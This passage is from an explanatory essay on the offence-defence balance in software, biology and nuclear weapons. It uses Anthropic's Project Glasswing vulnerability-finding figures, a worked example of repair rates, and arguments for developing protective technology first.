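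The United States has cut some of this work. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer used. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that such vaccines did not protect well against infections like COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine scientists disagreed and pointed out that manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus faster than most other kinds.

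### Software: finding is faster than fixing

Software has a defensive advantage over biology because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user almost for free. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos to defenders.

Flaws have been fixed more slowly than they have been found. By 2 November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic says 629 of 5,087 reported flaws have been repaired. The German site KIberblick explains that Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released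 a repair, while VulnCheck's includes only those labelled "fixed" in the ledger.

Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only about one reported flaw in eight. That was a higher share than in May, when they had repaired 97 of 1,596, but the number of unrepaired flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. People also have to install a repair before it protects them.

Checking reports also takes time. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws, and judged 94% of those real. But that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Large companies have done better. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to HotHardware's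 *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial reason to overstate the danger, but this finding makes the danger look smaller. The finding is weaker evidence about flaws that are still secret, since attackers with similar AI could find them independently.

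### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to cause harm with those a defender needs to prevent it. The balance can shift as a technology improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any of the flaws it found that the defender hasn't repaired.

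| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs everything it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, better tools for finding flaws first make the program less safe and then much safer. If it repairs only one in eight of the flaws it finds, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Speeding up repairs may therefore now matter more than finding more flaws. The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time.

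In biology, the balance between offence and defence is harder to judge. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned in 2017 that offence might dominate if the cost and skill needed to make advanced biological weapons fell far enough. They also thought that better diagnostics, vaccines and surveillance could cut the risk of extinction by many orders of magnitude. Defenders have to prepare everywhere for an attacker who can choose the time and the organism, but they can stop an epidemic without blocking every infection.

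Nuclear weapons favour the attacker most, because a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead, more than 1,600 of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed long-range warheads would remain. President Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome, in 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion, but a rival can respond with more missiles and decoys, usually for less money. Shelters can save some lives, and Switzerland has places for nearly all its residents.

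A very good missile shield could also be dangerous, because it might give a country the safe first strike that Bostrom warns about. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 limiting their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002. Respirators and vaccines pose much less of this problem, though an army that has them could use biological weapons with less risk to its own troops.

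### Protective technology first

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that defences are ready before the threats arrive. Project Glasswing is a small example, since defenders got Mythos before the public did, but the head start is useful only if they finish their repairs in that time.

One objection is that nobody can steer the order of discovery very well. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann weren't trying to make a weapon when they discovered fission, and Leo Szilard could not stop others from publishing what followed. This objection is strong against plans that depend on delaying a discovery, but weaker against plans to build more of what already exists, because a government can buy respirators without predicting future discoveries. The bigger obstacle to building more is keeping up the funding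 between emergencies.

Defensive research can also be dual-use. Flu researchers defended the disputed bird flu experiments as preparation for a natural pandemic, and the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside institutes that made medicines. An AI model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. The problem is greatest when defenders have to create a threat to study it. Filters, masks and wastewater testing mostly don't require that, which is a good reason to fund them before more ambitious research on dangerous organisms.

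Poorer countries tend to get protection late. By the end of 2021, a year after Britain and the United States began vaccinating against COVID-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that is meant to make vaccine sharing fairer, but they left the details to a separate annex. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to care, because a virus that keeps spreading elsewhere can change enough to escape their vaccines.
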